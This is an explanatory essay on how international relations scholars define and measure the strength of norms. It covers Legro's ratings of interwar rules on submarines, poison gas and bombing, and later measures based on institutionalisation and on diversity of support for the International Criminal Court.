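# Measuring the robustness of international norms

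## What an international norm is and what makes it robust

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states, or other actors in world politics, ought to behave. Governments expect one another to let women vote, keep slavery illegal and spare medical staff in war, and a government that did otherwise would be expected to justify itself. Some norms hold under heavy pressure, while others give way quickly. Scholars of international relations call this difference norm strength or robustness, but they have never agreed on how to measure it. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) criticizes the field's inconsistent terms and lack of agreed measures. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) found that assessments still vary widely depending on the concepts a scholar starts from.

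### The parts of a norm

The usual definition of a norm comes from Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, presents this alongside a second common definition, which refers to collective expectations about proper behaviour. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks these definitions into three components: an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform (or avoid) the action. A community must share all three, and they must be specific enough to identify a violator.

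Her example is the norm that good governments ought to regulate elections so that they are free and fair. Without the government, this becomes a moral principle, "elections ought to be regulated", which nobody in particular can break. Many sentiments in world politics are like this. For example, people agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but where they hold no one responsible for housing the homeless, they can feel sad about homelessness without being able to shame anyone for it.

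The sense of obligation matters just as much, because people can praise an act without caring at all when others fail to do it. In April 2017, forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. Jurkovich calls this praiseworthy but doubts that it reflected a norm, because states often fail to pay such pledges and seem to suffer little for it.

Gallagher and Docherty (2022), in *What role[s] do expectations play in norm dynamics?*, object that scholars use the word "expectation" in several ways without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm when they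 have both kinds of expectation and prefer to conform on that condition, so one kind can disappear while the other remains.

A norm can be robust and still be vile. Slaveholders, and many people who owned no slaves, once thought slavery appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery could not have existed without that belief.

### Habits, conventions, laws and interests

Several other things produce regular behaviour and can be mistaken for norms. The simplest is habit. Most American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody criticises those who don't.

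A convention solves a coordination problem. Drivers keep to the right because the other drivers do, and each of them would gladly keep to the left if everyone else switched. No one has to resist a temptation. (The sociologist Max Weber used "convention" for rules backed by the disapproval of others, which are norms in the sense used here, so older texts can confuse.)

Legal rules come closer to norms, since they also name an actor and an action. But a statute can be valid before anyone has heard of it, whereas a norm known to only one person is just that person's opinion. As an example of a law without a norm, Jurkovich recalls that students in her college dormitory streamed films illegally and lost no standing by it. The United States has also ratified the United Nations convention against torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll 63 per cent of American respondents thought torture was often or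 sometimes justified, and only 15 per cent said it never was. She takes this as evidence that the American public has no norm against torture. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the poll recorded what people themselves believed, and a norm depends at least as much on what they think others expect of them. The two can differ widely. In a study reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

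A state may also comply with a norm out of plain interest. If it has no land mines and no border that it wants to mine, it will lay none, and no norm is needed to explain why. By contrast, the United States wanted to go on using land mines in Korea in the 1990s, against a growing movement to ban them, and American officials kept explaining why they had to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the officials would have had no need to explain this if there had been no norm against mines.

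### What a violation proves

A norm can survive many breaches, whereas a single planet off its predicted course is enough to refute a law of physics. The rule against drunk driving stands even though some people break it, and it might stand even if half the drivers in a country were drunk, depending on how everyone else treated them. Scholars of international regimes (the principles, rules and procedures by which states manage an area such as trade) made this argument in the 1980s. They concluded that researchers should spend less time counting breaches and more time studying what violators say in their defence and how others respond.

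In one of their cases, France imposed emergency measures against imports after the unrest of May 1968 and asked its partners in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, for understanding. The partners gave it, although nothing in the treaty or in the facts obliged them to. By granting the exception France had pleaded for, they treated the rule as still in force, whereas a tally of violations would count the episode against it. Other scholars read the same exchange as cynicism and complicity, so what states say can be interpreted in more than one way. Conduct alone settles whether a rule is still in force only in the extreme case, where violations are common and persistent and nobody bothers to excuse them.

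Jurkovich goes further and treats a social response to violation as both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm. She considers verbal justification neither, because people who give to charity also say that it was the right thing to do. This is a fair objection to measuring norms by counting moral language in speeches. It applies less to the Korean example, where American officials were excusing a failure to comply, because people rarely make excuses for omitting an act of optional generosity. "Necessary" also seems too strong, because if nobody ever breaks a norm, there is no violation to respond to.

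Behaviour can also make a norm seem absent when it exists. In 1972 the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving at the time, hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch and avoided accepting gifts they would have to return. An observer who counted shared meals would conclude that the Ik had no norm of sharing, yet that norm is the best explanation for the solitary hunting. In *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025) similarly distinguish norms from practices because each can change without the other. Most outside observers of United Nations peacekeeping see large changes in when and how peacekeepers use force, while practitioners often report continuity.

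### The life cycle of norms

The best-known account of how norms grow is Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade a number of states to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, for example, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped to found what became the Red Cross and to bring about the first Geneva Convention. If enough states adopt the norm, it passes a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. More governments then adopt it because their peers have and because they want to look and feel respectable. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to spread to twenty states, about a third of all states at the time, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm and conform almost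 without thinking.

This scheme puts events in order but doesn't measure a norm's strength. Two norms in the middle of a cascade may differ greatly in how much pressure they could withstand. The tipping point helps little, because Finnemore and Sikkink observe that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm but concede that nobody has criteria for predicting where or when it will happen. Some states' support also matters more than others'. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support for the campaign against those weapons mattered more than that of a country that had none. In the last stage of the cycle, when a norm is most powerful, there is less evidence of it because people no longer discuss it.

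Scholars placed the tipping point for women's suffrage at 1930 by looking back at the pattern of adoption before and after that year. In practice, a norm counts as having tipped if many states went on to adopt it, so tipping cannot explain why they adopted it.

### The circularity problem

Measures of strength have the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know why states kept one rule and broke another. She concludes that the first norm was strong and the second weak, but her only evidence is that states kept the first and broke the second. She has correlated compliance with itself, so she would find a perfect correlation even if norms had no influence.

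Finnemore and Sikkink insist on identifying a norm, and judging its strength, separately from the conduct it is meant to explain. Using earlier compliance to predict later compliance does little to achieve this separation. If a weapon was militarily useless in two successive decades, states will have left it unused in both, and the first decade will predict the second even if there is no norm.

So the score has to come from other material, such as what governments said and signed, what they wrote into domestic law, and how they treated violators. *Which norms matter?* (Legro 1997) proposed three criteria for this purpose: specificity, durability and concordance. Any such criterion also needs coding rules, which are written instructions precise enough that two people working independently would give the same treaty or speech the same score. Without these rules, a scholar who already knows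 that a treaty failed can always find a vague clause in it.

The sample has to include failures as well. If researchers study only successes, every trait the successes share will look like a cause of success. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage and against slavery also campaigned for temperance, with a powerful organisation behind them, but that norm never reached a tipping point. On Jurkovich's definition, however, a campaign that never produced a shared expectation never produced a norm. Researchers can still include such cases by scoring candidate norms, including proposals, on a scale that starts at zero.

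The regime scholars of the 1980s had a more basic objection. They argued that a norm guides or justifies conduct but does not cause it in the way that a bullet causes death, so researchers should treat norms as variables very sparingly. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that norms are often reasons for action rather than physical causes, but they still want systematic evidence and tests against rival explanations. Their position seems more workable, provided that nobody mistakes the score for a direct measurement, since someone has to interpret each speech before it can be coded.

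### Norms of forbearance

A forbearance norm is a norm against doing something that an actor is able to do and could gain from. The ban on land mines is a forbearance norm for any army that has mines and a border to defend, and a norm against building certain kinds of AI system would be another. Both conditions must hold, so a norm against blockading neighbours is not a forbearance norm for a country without a navy.

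Norms of restraint are unusually hard to measure because the evidence for them is an act that did not happen. Each country that gave women the vote changed a law on a known date, so researchers could count the changes. Restraint usually leaves no such record, and a norm is only one possible explanation for it. The government may have lacked the means, seen no profit in the act, feared retaliation, or never thought of it. It may also have gone ahead in secret.

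In its first fifty years, *International Organization*, the journal that published Finnemore and Sikkink's article, ran only one piece on gender or women. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm was so well internalised that it did not occur to authors to submit such articles, so editors did not need to reject them. That may well be right, but the publication record would look the same if authors had simply lacked interest in the subject. The same problem arises in much larger cases, above all the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, which some scholars attribute to a norm and others to fear.

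Researchers can look for temptation, a situation in which an actor could break the norm and expects to gain by it. Restraint without temptation doesn't show whether the norm is robust. Temptation may leave traces, such as a proposal that colleagues rejected as unthinkable, a public excuse, or a burdensome workaround like the lone hunts of the Ik. Governments seldom publish rejected proposals while they still matter.

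## Specificity, durability and concordance

Between the two world wars, governments signed treaties against several ways of fighting, but the Second World War made most of those treaties look futile. The British historian E. H. Carr concluded that moral rules do little to constrain powerful states. Legro notes that sceptics were still using Carr's argument in the 1990s, against a growing literature that put norms at the centre of world politics. To test the two views, he judged how robust each norm in the interwar treaties was on the eve of the war, and then checked whether states kept the robust norms and broke the weak ones.

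### The three criteria

Specificity is how well states understand what a norm requires. The coder asks whether the rule is simple or needs a long list of what it does and does not cover, and whether governments disagree about its limits. Even a well-drafted ban on poison gas loses specificity if its signatories are split over whether it covers tear gas.

Durability is how long a norm has been in force and how well it has withstood challenges. The coder asks whether the norm has long had legitimacy and whether other states penalised violators. A violation can therefore be evidence for or against a norm's durability, depending on whether other states penalised it.

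Concordance is how widely states accept a norm in their diplomacy and treaties. It depends on whether governments agree that the rule is acceptable, whether they stake their reputations on it by publicly approving or ratifying it, and whether they attach special conditions. A state that signs but reserves the right to ignore the rule in certain wars adds less to concordance than one that signs without conditions.

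Legro codes all of this from evidence that predates the outcome he wants to explain. For the Second World War, that means treaties, conference records and violations up to the summer of 1939. A coder therefore cannot count the U-boat sinkings of liners in the autumn of 1939 against the submarine rule. This removes most of the circularity described earlier, but some remains because durability depends partly on past conduct.

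### Submarines

By custom, a warship had to stop and search an enemy merchant ship, and bring everyone aboard to safety before sinking it. A submarine can do this only on the surface, where it is slow and a single gun can sink it. Germany stopped following this rule during the First World War. The best-known result, described in the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*, was the sinking of the liner Lusitania in 1915, which killed 1,198 people. After the war Britain led an effort to ban submarines, partly to protect its lead in surface warships and its sea trade, but the other naval powers refused. The Washington treaty of 1922 would instead have held submarines to the same law as surface ships, but France never ratified it and it never took effect.

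The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restated the rule, and a protocol of 1936 opened it to every state. The short text barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before placing the passengers, crew and ship's papers in safety, and lifeboats far out at sea did not count as safety. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search. Governments still disagreed about armed merchant ships.

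More than forty states accepted the protocol before the war, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union. Japan also signed, although it had walked out of talks on limiting navies earlier the same year. The rule had also survived a recent challenge. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, submarines that everyone knew were Italian, though nobody said so officially, were sinking ships in the Mediterranean. Britain, France and several other states met at Nyon in Switzerland and agreed to hunt any submarine that attacked merchant ships in this way, and the attacks soon fell off.

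### Chemical weapons

In 1899, before gas warfare began, a declaration at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. In 1915 the German army evaded this wording by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 replaced the old wording with a much broader ban on using chemical weapons in war.

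The ban was simple to state but less complete than it looked. Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept the right to retaliate in kind and considered themselves bound only towards other parties, which made the ban a promise not to use gas first. Governments also disagreed about whether it covered tear gas. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify until the 1970s. In 1935 and 1936, Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia, although both countries were parties to the protocol. The League of Nations had already imposed limited economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion. It took no significant further action over the gas, and lifted the sanctions in the summer of 1936.

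### Strategic bombing

States never agreed on a rule for bombing cities. A Hague declaration had forbidden dropping explosives from balloons, but several major powers did not join when it came up for renewal in 1907. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that would have limited air attack to military objectives and forbidden bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government put them into force. The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 discussed abolishing bombers. Britain wanted to keep them for "police purposes" in outlying regions, which mostly meant controlling colonial subjects, and the conference ended without a treaty.

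Most governments said they opposed attacks on civilians as such. They could not agree on whether fair targets included a factory in a crowded district, the workers' housing around it, or the morale of the people who lived there. States had bombed cities in the First World War, in Spain and in China, and had faced little beyond condemnation.

Some advocates of air power also did not accept that sparing civilians was the moral course. They argued that the threat of attacks on cities would deter war or end it quickly, and so save lives.

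| Norm | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Legro's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sinking of merchant ships without warning and rescue | Clear procedure; dispute over armed merchant ships | Collapsed in 1914–18; defended at Nyon in 1937 | More than forty states, few conditions | Highest |
| No use of chemical weapons | Simple ban; dispute over tear gas | Collapsed in 1914–18; Italy broke it in 1935–36 at little cost | Wide, but with reservations and without the United States and Japan | Middle |
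| No bombing of civilians | No agreed definition of a legitimate target | Repeated violations, hardly any penalties | No treaty in force | Lowest |

The submarine rule ranks above the rule on gas, which may seem odd given how the two weapons fared after 1918. According to a talk at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, people had condemned both as barbaric during the war, but afterwards only the attempts to ban gas succeeded, while navies came to accept the submarine as an ordinary weapon. It attributed the difference to how governments had talked about each weapon, used it and built it into their institutions during the war, and to the campaigns against gas that followed.

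This doesn't contradict Legro's ranking, because the two comparisons concern different norms. The norm against having submarines at all failed in the 1920s, while the one Legro rated accepted submarines and regulated what their captains could do to merchant ships. But the distinction points to a weakness in the submarine rule that the three criteria miss. A navy that kept the rule still had to send the same boats to sea with the same torpedoes and rely on each captain to hold his fire, whereas an army that has renounced gas can leave its gas shells in the depot.

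### The test on eight cases

Legro predicted from the ratings that states would respect the submarine rule and break the rule on bombing. His prediction for gas, whose norm was rated as middling, was mixed. He compared these predictions with eight cases, each covering one state's conduct with one of the three weapons during the Second World War.

The norm ratings matched 3.5 of the 8 outcomes, with two clear hits, three clear misses and three mixed predictions that earned half a point each. Counting the mixed predictions as misses lowers the score to 2, and counting them as hits raises it to 5. Whether norm strength appears to predict outcomes worse than guessing or slightly better therefore depends on the scoring convention used for chemical weapons.

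Another problem with the half points is that they were guaranteed. A mixed prediction would still have been half right if a country had used mustard gas on a large scale, so only five of the eight cases tested the norm ratings. The prediction was mixed only because Legro had placed the gas norm in the middle. A coder who thought that the simplicity of the ban outweighed its reservations would have rated the norm higher and predicted restraint, which would have produced the score of 5 under the same scoring rule.

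Legro's rival explanation was organisational culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. It did much better, matching 7 of the 8 outcomes. Coin tosses would get seven or more right about 3.5 per cent of the time. That figure makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because it treats the cases as independent even though Britain and Germany were watching and responding to each other throughout.

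### The submarine rule breaks first

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The captain had broken his orders, which still required him to follow the protocol. Berlin tightened the orders for a time, then relaxed them step by step. By the end of autumn U-boats were sinking British merchant ships on sight, and in August 1940 Germany declared the waters around Britain a zone where neutral ships could also be sunk on sight. In the spring of 1940 Britain ordered its own submarines to attack on sight off southern Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

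The norm against bombing, the weakest of the three, lasted longer, at least between Britain and Germany. The German air force bombed Warsaw in September 1939, but for the first eight months of the war the British air force mostly dropped leaflets on German cities and kept its bombs for warships. It began attacking industry in the Ruhr in May 1940, after the German bombing of Rotterdam, and the raids on London and Berlin followed in late summer. Neither side made major use of gas on a European battlefield during the war, though both had large stocks. British commanders planned to spray it on the beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, and in 1944 Churchill pressed his military chiefs to consider using it against German cities, but they advised against it.

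The norm with the highest rating therefore gave way first. There are several ways to take this, and they don't exclude one another.

One reading is that conduct depends on the temptation to break a norm as well as on the norm's robustness. Britain lived on imports. Germany's surface fleet was far too small to stop them, and surprise was a submarine's main advantage, so Germany had a lot to gain by breaking the submarine rule. Gas offered a much smaller gain, because the enemy could answer in kind and soldiers on both sides had masks. On this reading, the temptation to break the strong norm on submarines was much greater than the temptation to break the middling norm on gas. The outcome is then weak evidence about whether the ratings were right. But ratings of this kind cannot predict conduct by themselves, and comparing norms is misleading unless the temptations are similar.

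This explanation must be incomplete, though. In 1939 the German navy had fifty-seven submarines, fewer than half of them suited to the Atlantic, and sinking neutral ships risked bringing the United States into the war, as it had in 1917. A cautious planner could have decided to wait. Legro argues that the navy's own habits of thought mattered more than this calculation.

The rating may also have been too generous. The one term in the protocol that governments disputed was "merchant vessel", and that dispute affected a large part of the war at sea. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. German officers said that such ships were part of the British war effort. Even the Nuremberg judges declined to convict Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of the U-boats, for attacks on armed British merchant ships. In peacetime the dispute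 had looked like a small gap in an otherwise clear rule, and a coder working in 1938 could understandably have missed its importance. But it suggests that the number of disputed terms matters less than how many real cases fall under them.

Specificity helps others to recognise a breach, but it may also make a norm more brittle. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, looked at six cases in which states challenged an established norm. They argue that when the challengers are stronger than the defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A vague norm in a stable setting survives because states reinterpret it to cover less, while a precise norm in changing circumstances leaves no room for reinterpretation and dies. Their account fits the submarine rule rather well. Radio, aircraft and armed merchantmen had made it dangerous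 for a submarine to surface and rescue a crew, and no captain could claim that people left in the water were in a place of safety.

### Did the norm fail or only the prediction?

Under Legro's test, a breach counts as a failure. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject this standard in *Why norms rarely die*, as the regime scholars did in the 1980s. They add that norms outlast violations because they belong to larger structures of rules, and that this is visible only over a long period. One of their four examples is the submarine norm, which Panke and Petersohn had listed as dead or dying in an earlier article. Percy and Sandholtz maintain that it changed but did not disappear.

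The Nuremberg judgment gives them some support. *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, an article from CIMSEC, an American forum on maritime security, recounts that the tribunal found Dönitz in violation of the 1936 protocol. So the judges still treated the protocol as binding, although the main naval powers had ignored it for six years. But they declined to base his sentence on those breaches, because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way. It seems fair to read this either as a court upholding a rule or as a court admitting that nobody had kept it.

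The rule is still formally in force. An article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, an American association, cites the US Navy's handbook, which calls the rules on submarine attacks against enemy merchant shipping "one of the least developed areas of the law of armed conflict". Yet the norm scored well on specificity in 1939, and the text of the protocol hasn't become vaguer since. Naval lawyers now have to reconcile it with how submarines fought in the war and with later law that permits attacks on military objectives, so those it applies to no longer share one understanding of it.

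Percy and Sandholtz argue persuasively that the breakdown of 1939 did not end the norm, but their argument does less to save Legro's test than it may seem to. Legro asked whether more robust norms restrain states more, and a norm has not restrained captains who ignore it, even if it survives in courtrooms and handbooks.

The ratings match state behavior better if submarines are excluded. Legro rated the norm against gas above the norm against bombing, and states held back more with gas. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds the same order across the twentieth century: states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, while limits on attacking civilians have generally failed. We would expect this pattern if the three criteria measure something real, but also if gas were less useful to armies than bombs.

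### Organisational culture

Legro's rival explanation starts with the way of fighting that each armed service comes to regard as proper long before a war begins. The service buys weapons, trains its people and interprets intelligence accordingly. When a crisis comes, the generals and admirals bring political leaders the options they have prepared for and explain why the others won't work. A service whose culture favours a forbidden weapon will see reasons to use it and evidence that the enemy has already done so. If the weapon doesn't fit the culture, the service tends to neglect it, even when it could be useful.

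The German submarine arm saw itself as a force for raiding merchant shipping. The Royal Navy thought of war at sea as a contest between battle fleets and valued submarines mainly for attacking warships. The British air force had justified its existence as a separate service by claiming that bombers could win a war on their own, whereas the German air force put more emphasis on supporting the army. Professional soldiers in most countries disliked gas because it was hard to control and slowed their own advance.

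In an earlier article, *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro tested this argument on wartime decisions to use force, which he considered a least likely case. Leaders fighting for national survival have strong reason to overrule bureaucratic habits. If those habits still shape what leaders do, they probably matter in calmer settings too.

Seven out of eight is impressive, but the comparison slightly favoured organisational culture. An international norm gives the same prediction for every country, so when two belligerents behaved differently with the same weapon, the norm account had to be wrong about at least one of them. Legro assessed culture country by country, so it could be right about both. A fairer comparison would have used a measure of how far each country had absorbed the norm, for instance in its naval manuals and officer training. Such a measure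 would have overlapped heavily with organisational culture, which may be why the two are so hard to tell apart.

Norms and military culture also influence each other. *Most humane of all weapons*, a study of air power between the wars, disputes the usual account, in which a growing norm against harming civilians led American air forces to adopt precision bombing. It argues that the doctrine came first, and that as precision technology became available, air officers adopted the language of sparing civilians to justify what they already wanted to do. In doing so they strengthened the norm but also changed it, so that it came to depend more on careful aiming than on how many civilians died. If this is right, norm and culture were not independent, rival explanations, at least in the American case, and some of what a coder would record as support for the norm was a by-product of military planning.

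Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and security, raise a different objection. In *Culture Clash*, a critical review of cultural theories in security studies, Desch accepts that these theories may usefully supplement realist ones but does not think they replace them. Chemical weapons are the obvious case for this objection, since fear of retaliation, distaste among officers and respect for the Geneva Protocol all predict the same restraint.

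### Few cases, no formula

Eight cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, because a single reversal would move the norm score by a full point. Pairing the three weapons with the six or seven largest belligerents would give about twenty possible cases, so Legro left out more than he included. Some exclusions are hard to avoid, because we cannot learn about restraint in bombing from a country without long-range bombers. But the choice of countries affects how effective the gas norm looks, since Japan used gas against Chinese troops in the same years that Britain and Germany held back.

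There is also no formula for combining the three criteria. Legro describes each norm on all three and then makes an overall judgement. Suppose a coder scores each criterion from 1 to 3. One norm gets 3 for specificity, 1 for durability and 3 for concordance, and another gets 2 for each. Adding the scores puts the first norm ahead by 7 to 6, but taking each norm's lowest score puts the second ahead by 2 to 1. Adding makes sense if wide acceptance can compensate for a short history, while taking the lowest score makes sense if a norm that nobody can define is useless however many states endorse it.

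This problem is less serious for the interwar norms than one might fear, because bombing comes last on every criterion and any sensible method would rank it at the bottom. The order of the other two, which produces the paradox, is less certain. The submarine rule is ahead on concordance, but "never use gas" is arguably the simpler instruction, and both norms had collapsed in the First World War. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* reports that later researchers also often combine several dimensions of robustness, so they still face the problem.

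The concordance criterion can count doubt about a norm as evidence of its strength. States restated the submarine rule in 1922, 1930 and 1936, and the scheme counts each restatement in the rule's favour. But governments seldom meet to reaffirm something that nobody doubts. They kept returning to submarines because Germany had broken the old custom so thoroughly and because they expected someone to do it again. Legro's questions partly address this problem by covering conditions and reservations as well as signatures, so a reaffirmation full of escape clauses would not score well. The 1936 protocol had hardly any, so it still scored high.

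It also matters who signed. Britain had the largest merchant fleet in the world and wanted the rule for its own protection. Germany accepted the protocol in November 1936, when it had only a few dozen submarines, most of them small coastal boats, and Hitler still hoped for an understanding with London. Neither government gave up anything it needed at the time. A coder counting acceptances would have recorded both the same way as acceptance by a state that was giving up a weapon it relied on.

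## Breadth of support and institutionalisation

Governments can easily sign agreements they don't intend to follow, so later scholars have looked for evidence of support that is harder to fake. Some examine what governments have created to implement a norm since accepting it, such as courts, offices and statutes. Others examine who accepts the norm and whether its supporters have much else in common.

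### Strength as collective expectation

In *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon start from principled ideas, which are beliefs about right and wrong, such as the belief that torturers should stand trial. On their definition, a norm is stronger the more states collectively expect one another to act on the idea behind it. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon propose two indicators: the level of international concordance with the idea and the degree of its international institutionalisation.

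Concordance here is close to Legro's criterion of the same name, and researchers code it in much the same way, from diplomatic statements and treaties. A government that calls trials one option among several expresses weaker support than one that calls them a duty. To measure institutionalisation, researchers look for treaties that contain the idea, bodies with the staff and money to carry it out, and procedures that start without a new political decision. A summit declaration would score near the bottom, and a permanent court with its own prosecutor near the top.

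Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon apply the indicators to two norms of transitional justice, or how societies deal with atrocities after a war or dictatorship. The norms are legal accountability, which calls for trials, and truth-seeking, which calls for an official inquiry into what happened, usually by a truth commission. They conclude that accountability became a norm in the early 1990s and is strong today, while truth-seeking emerged later and remains weak.

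Truth commissions are widely used but weakly institutionalised. Argentina appointed a commission on its disappeared in 1983, ten years before the United Nations Security Council created a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and dozens of countries have held truth commissions since. But no treaty obliges a state to hold one, and no permanent international body steps in when a state declines. It is also not clear that governments expect each other to hold them.

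This is also why neither indicator measures compliance. If strength consists of what states expect of one another, it might explain their conduct, so including conduct in the score would bring back the circularity problem. Conduct is also a poor guide to expectations, as the truth commissions suggest. A later chapter by the same pair, *Rethinking Norm Change* (2024), argues that scholars have concentrated on behaviour and on changes in a norm's content, and have neglected its strength. Content and strength can change independently; for example, a norm against war crimes may come to cover new weapons without any more governments accepting it.

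For the accountability norm, though, institutionalisation is harder to separate from compliance than it looks. The norm requires governments to put perpetrators on trial, so when they create a tribunal they build an institution and also partly comply. A coder who scores the tribunal under institutionalisation is therefore measuring some compliance as well. A ban on poison gas has no such overlap, because an army can comply without building anything. As a result, these scores may overstate the robustness of norms that require states to set something up, compared with norms that require restraint.

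### Supporters who differ from one another

Simmons and Jo (2019) argue in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that a norm is more robust when its supporters are diverse. They look for support among states with different interests and cultures, among international organisations, among people and groups outside government, and in institutions at the international, regional and domestic levels.

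Broad support may make a norm more robust for several reasons. Opponents find it harder to dismiss a norm as one region's special interest when governments elsewhere hold it too. Enforcement is more believable if some supporters have the means to enforce. Where one institution fails, another can take over, as the International Criminal Court (ICC) does when national courts are unable or unwilling to try a case. Public support makes it awkward for a government to drop a norm when it becomes inconvenient. Acceptance by rebel groups is stronger evidence of a norm's robustness than acceptance by a charity, because the rules of war bind rebel groups and may put them at a military disadvantage.

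Simmons and Jo suggest another reason by comparing a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio. An investor who holds only airline shares can lose heavily when fuel prices jump, while one who also holds shares in oil companies is less exposed. States will uphold a norm if the burden isn't too great, and events can increase that burden.

Suppose that ten states support a norm against war crimes. In any decade, each has a 10 per cent chance of facing a rebellion so serious that it abandons the norm, and the norm collapses if five or more abandon it. If the ten are neighbours and rebellion spreads across their borders, so that all ten face it or none do, the chance of collapse is 10 per cent. If they are scattered and their rebellions are unrelated, collapse requires at least five separate rebellions in the same decade, and the chance of that is about 0.16 per cent, or one in six hundred.

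On average, each group loses one member a decade. But the scattered group loses at least one member in 65 per cent of decades, while the neighbours lose nobody in 90 per cent of decades and all their members in the other 10 per cent. An observer who watched both groups for one decade would probably see a few defections in the first and none in the second, and could easily misjudge which norm is more robust.

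However, diversity helps only if most supporters would normally stay. If each state's chance of leaving rises to 60 per cent, the scattered group collapses in 83 per cent of decades, against 60 per cent for the neighbours. The shocks must also be unrelated. A new weapon that makes the forbidden act advantageous to every army at once is a single shock, however much the countries differ in religion or region. For a forbearance norm, diversity of interests probably matters more than diversity of culture, although Simmons and Jo count both.

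As an example of fragile support, they imagined a group of neighbouring countries, all exposed to rebels, that abandon the norm together. Something close to this happened in September 2025, when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced that they were leaving the ICC. The three countries border one another, and all had military governments fighting jihadist insurgents. The court still had about 120 other members, most of them far from the Sahel.

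### The evidence on international criminal law

Simmons and Jo test their approach on international criminal law, which holds individuals responsible for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its core norm is that those who commit these crimes should not go unpunished. The ICC, a permanent court for these cases, was established in 2002, when its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, entered into force.

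Governments have supported the norm unevenly. In 1993 the Security Council voted unanimously for the Yugoslav tribunal, although Russia was close to Serbia and could have vetoed it. In 2005 the United States and China abstained when the Council referred Sudan to the ICC, and in 2011 both voted to refer Libya. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria. Fifty-eight states had sponsored that proposal, fewer than half the number of states that belonged to the court, and by Simmons and Jo's count nearly 70 per cent of the sponsors were European. Simmons and Jo rate this support as weaker because it was so homogeneous, which a simple count of sponsors would not show.

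Public opinion of the ICC is more favourable than one might expect. In a 2005 Gallup poll of sixty-seven countries, about 45 per cent of people supported the court and 13 per cent had a negative opinion of it. The court had not yet issued an arrest warrant, so people can only have been judging what it stood for. Kenya was a harder test, because the court charged Uhuru Kenyatta over post-election violence, and after he became president in 2013 his government campaigned against the case until it collapsed. Even so, 61 per cent of Kenyans agreed that prosecution by the court was important for fighting impunity. But opinion followed political loyalties. As many as 87 per cent of the Luo, who mostly opposed Kenyatta, supported the court, compared with 34 to 44 per cent of the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, who mostly backed him. Some of the apparent support for the norm may therefore have been support for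 prosecuting a political rival.

The evidence on rebels is the most original and also the weakest. Only about 60 of roughly 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015 committed themselves to humanitarian rules. Simmons and Jo also analysed the wording of rebel documents and found that humanitarian words such as "children" and "human" became more common over time, while words tied to political demands, such as "nation", became rarer. They took the documents from an archive assembled by Geneva Call, an organisation that persuades armed groups to make humanitarian commitments. As Geneva Call signed up more groups, humanitarian language would have become more common in its archive even if rebels in general had not changed.

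Institutionalisation also increased. By 2018 about 120 states had joined the ICC, and states in every region had added national statutes against these crimes. Adding the two measures together counts some decisions twice, since states often change their criminal codes because they have joined the court. Conviction rates are even harder to interpret. The Special Court for Sierra Leone convicted defendants on 60 per cent of its charges of crimes against humanity, while the ICC had convicted only two people by the end of 2015. Simmons and Jo warn that a court can raise its rate by holding sham trials or by taking only the cases most likely to end in conviction.

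South Africa provides the best evidence that a norm is stronger when institutions at several levels support it. Its government tried to leave the International Criminal Court in 2016, but the high court ruled the attempt unconstitutional and the government revoked its withdrawal. Gambia also reversed its withdrawal, after voters removed the leader who had ordered it. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019.

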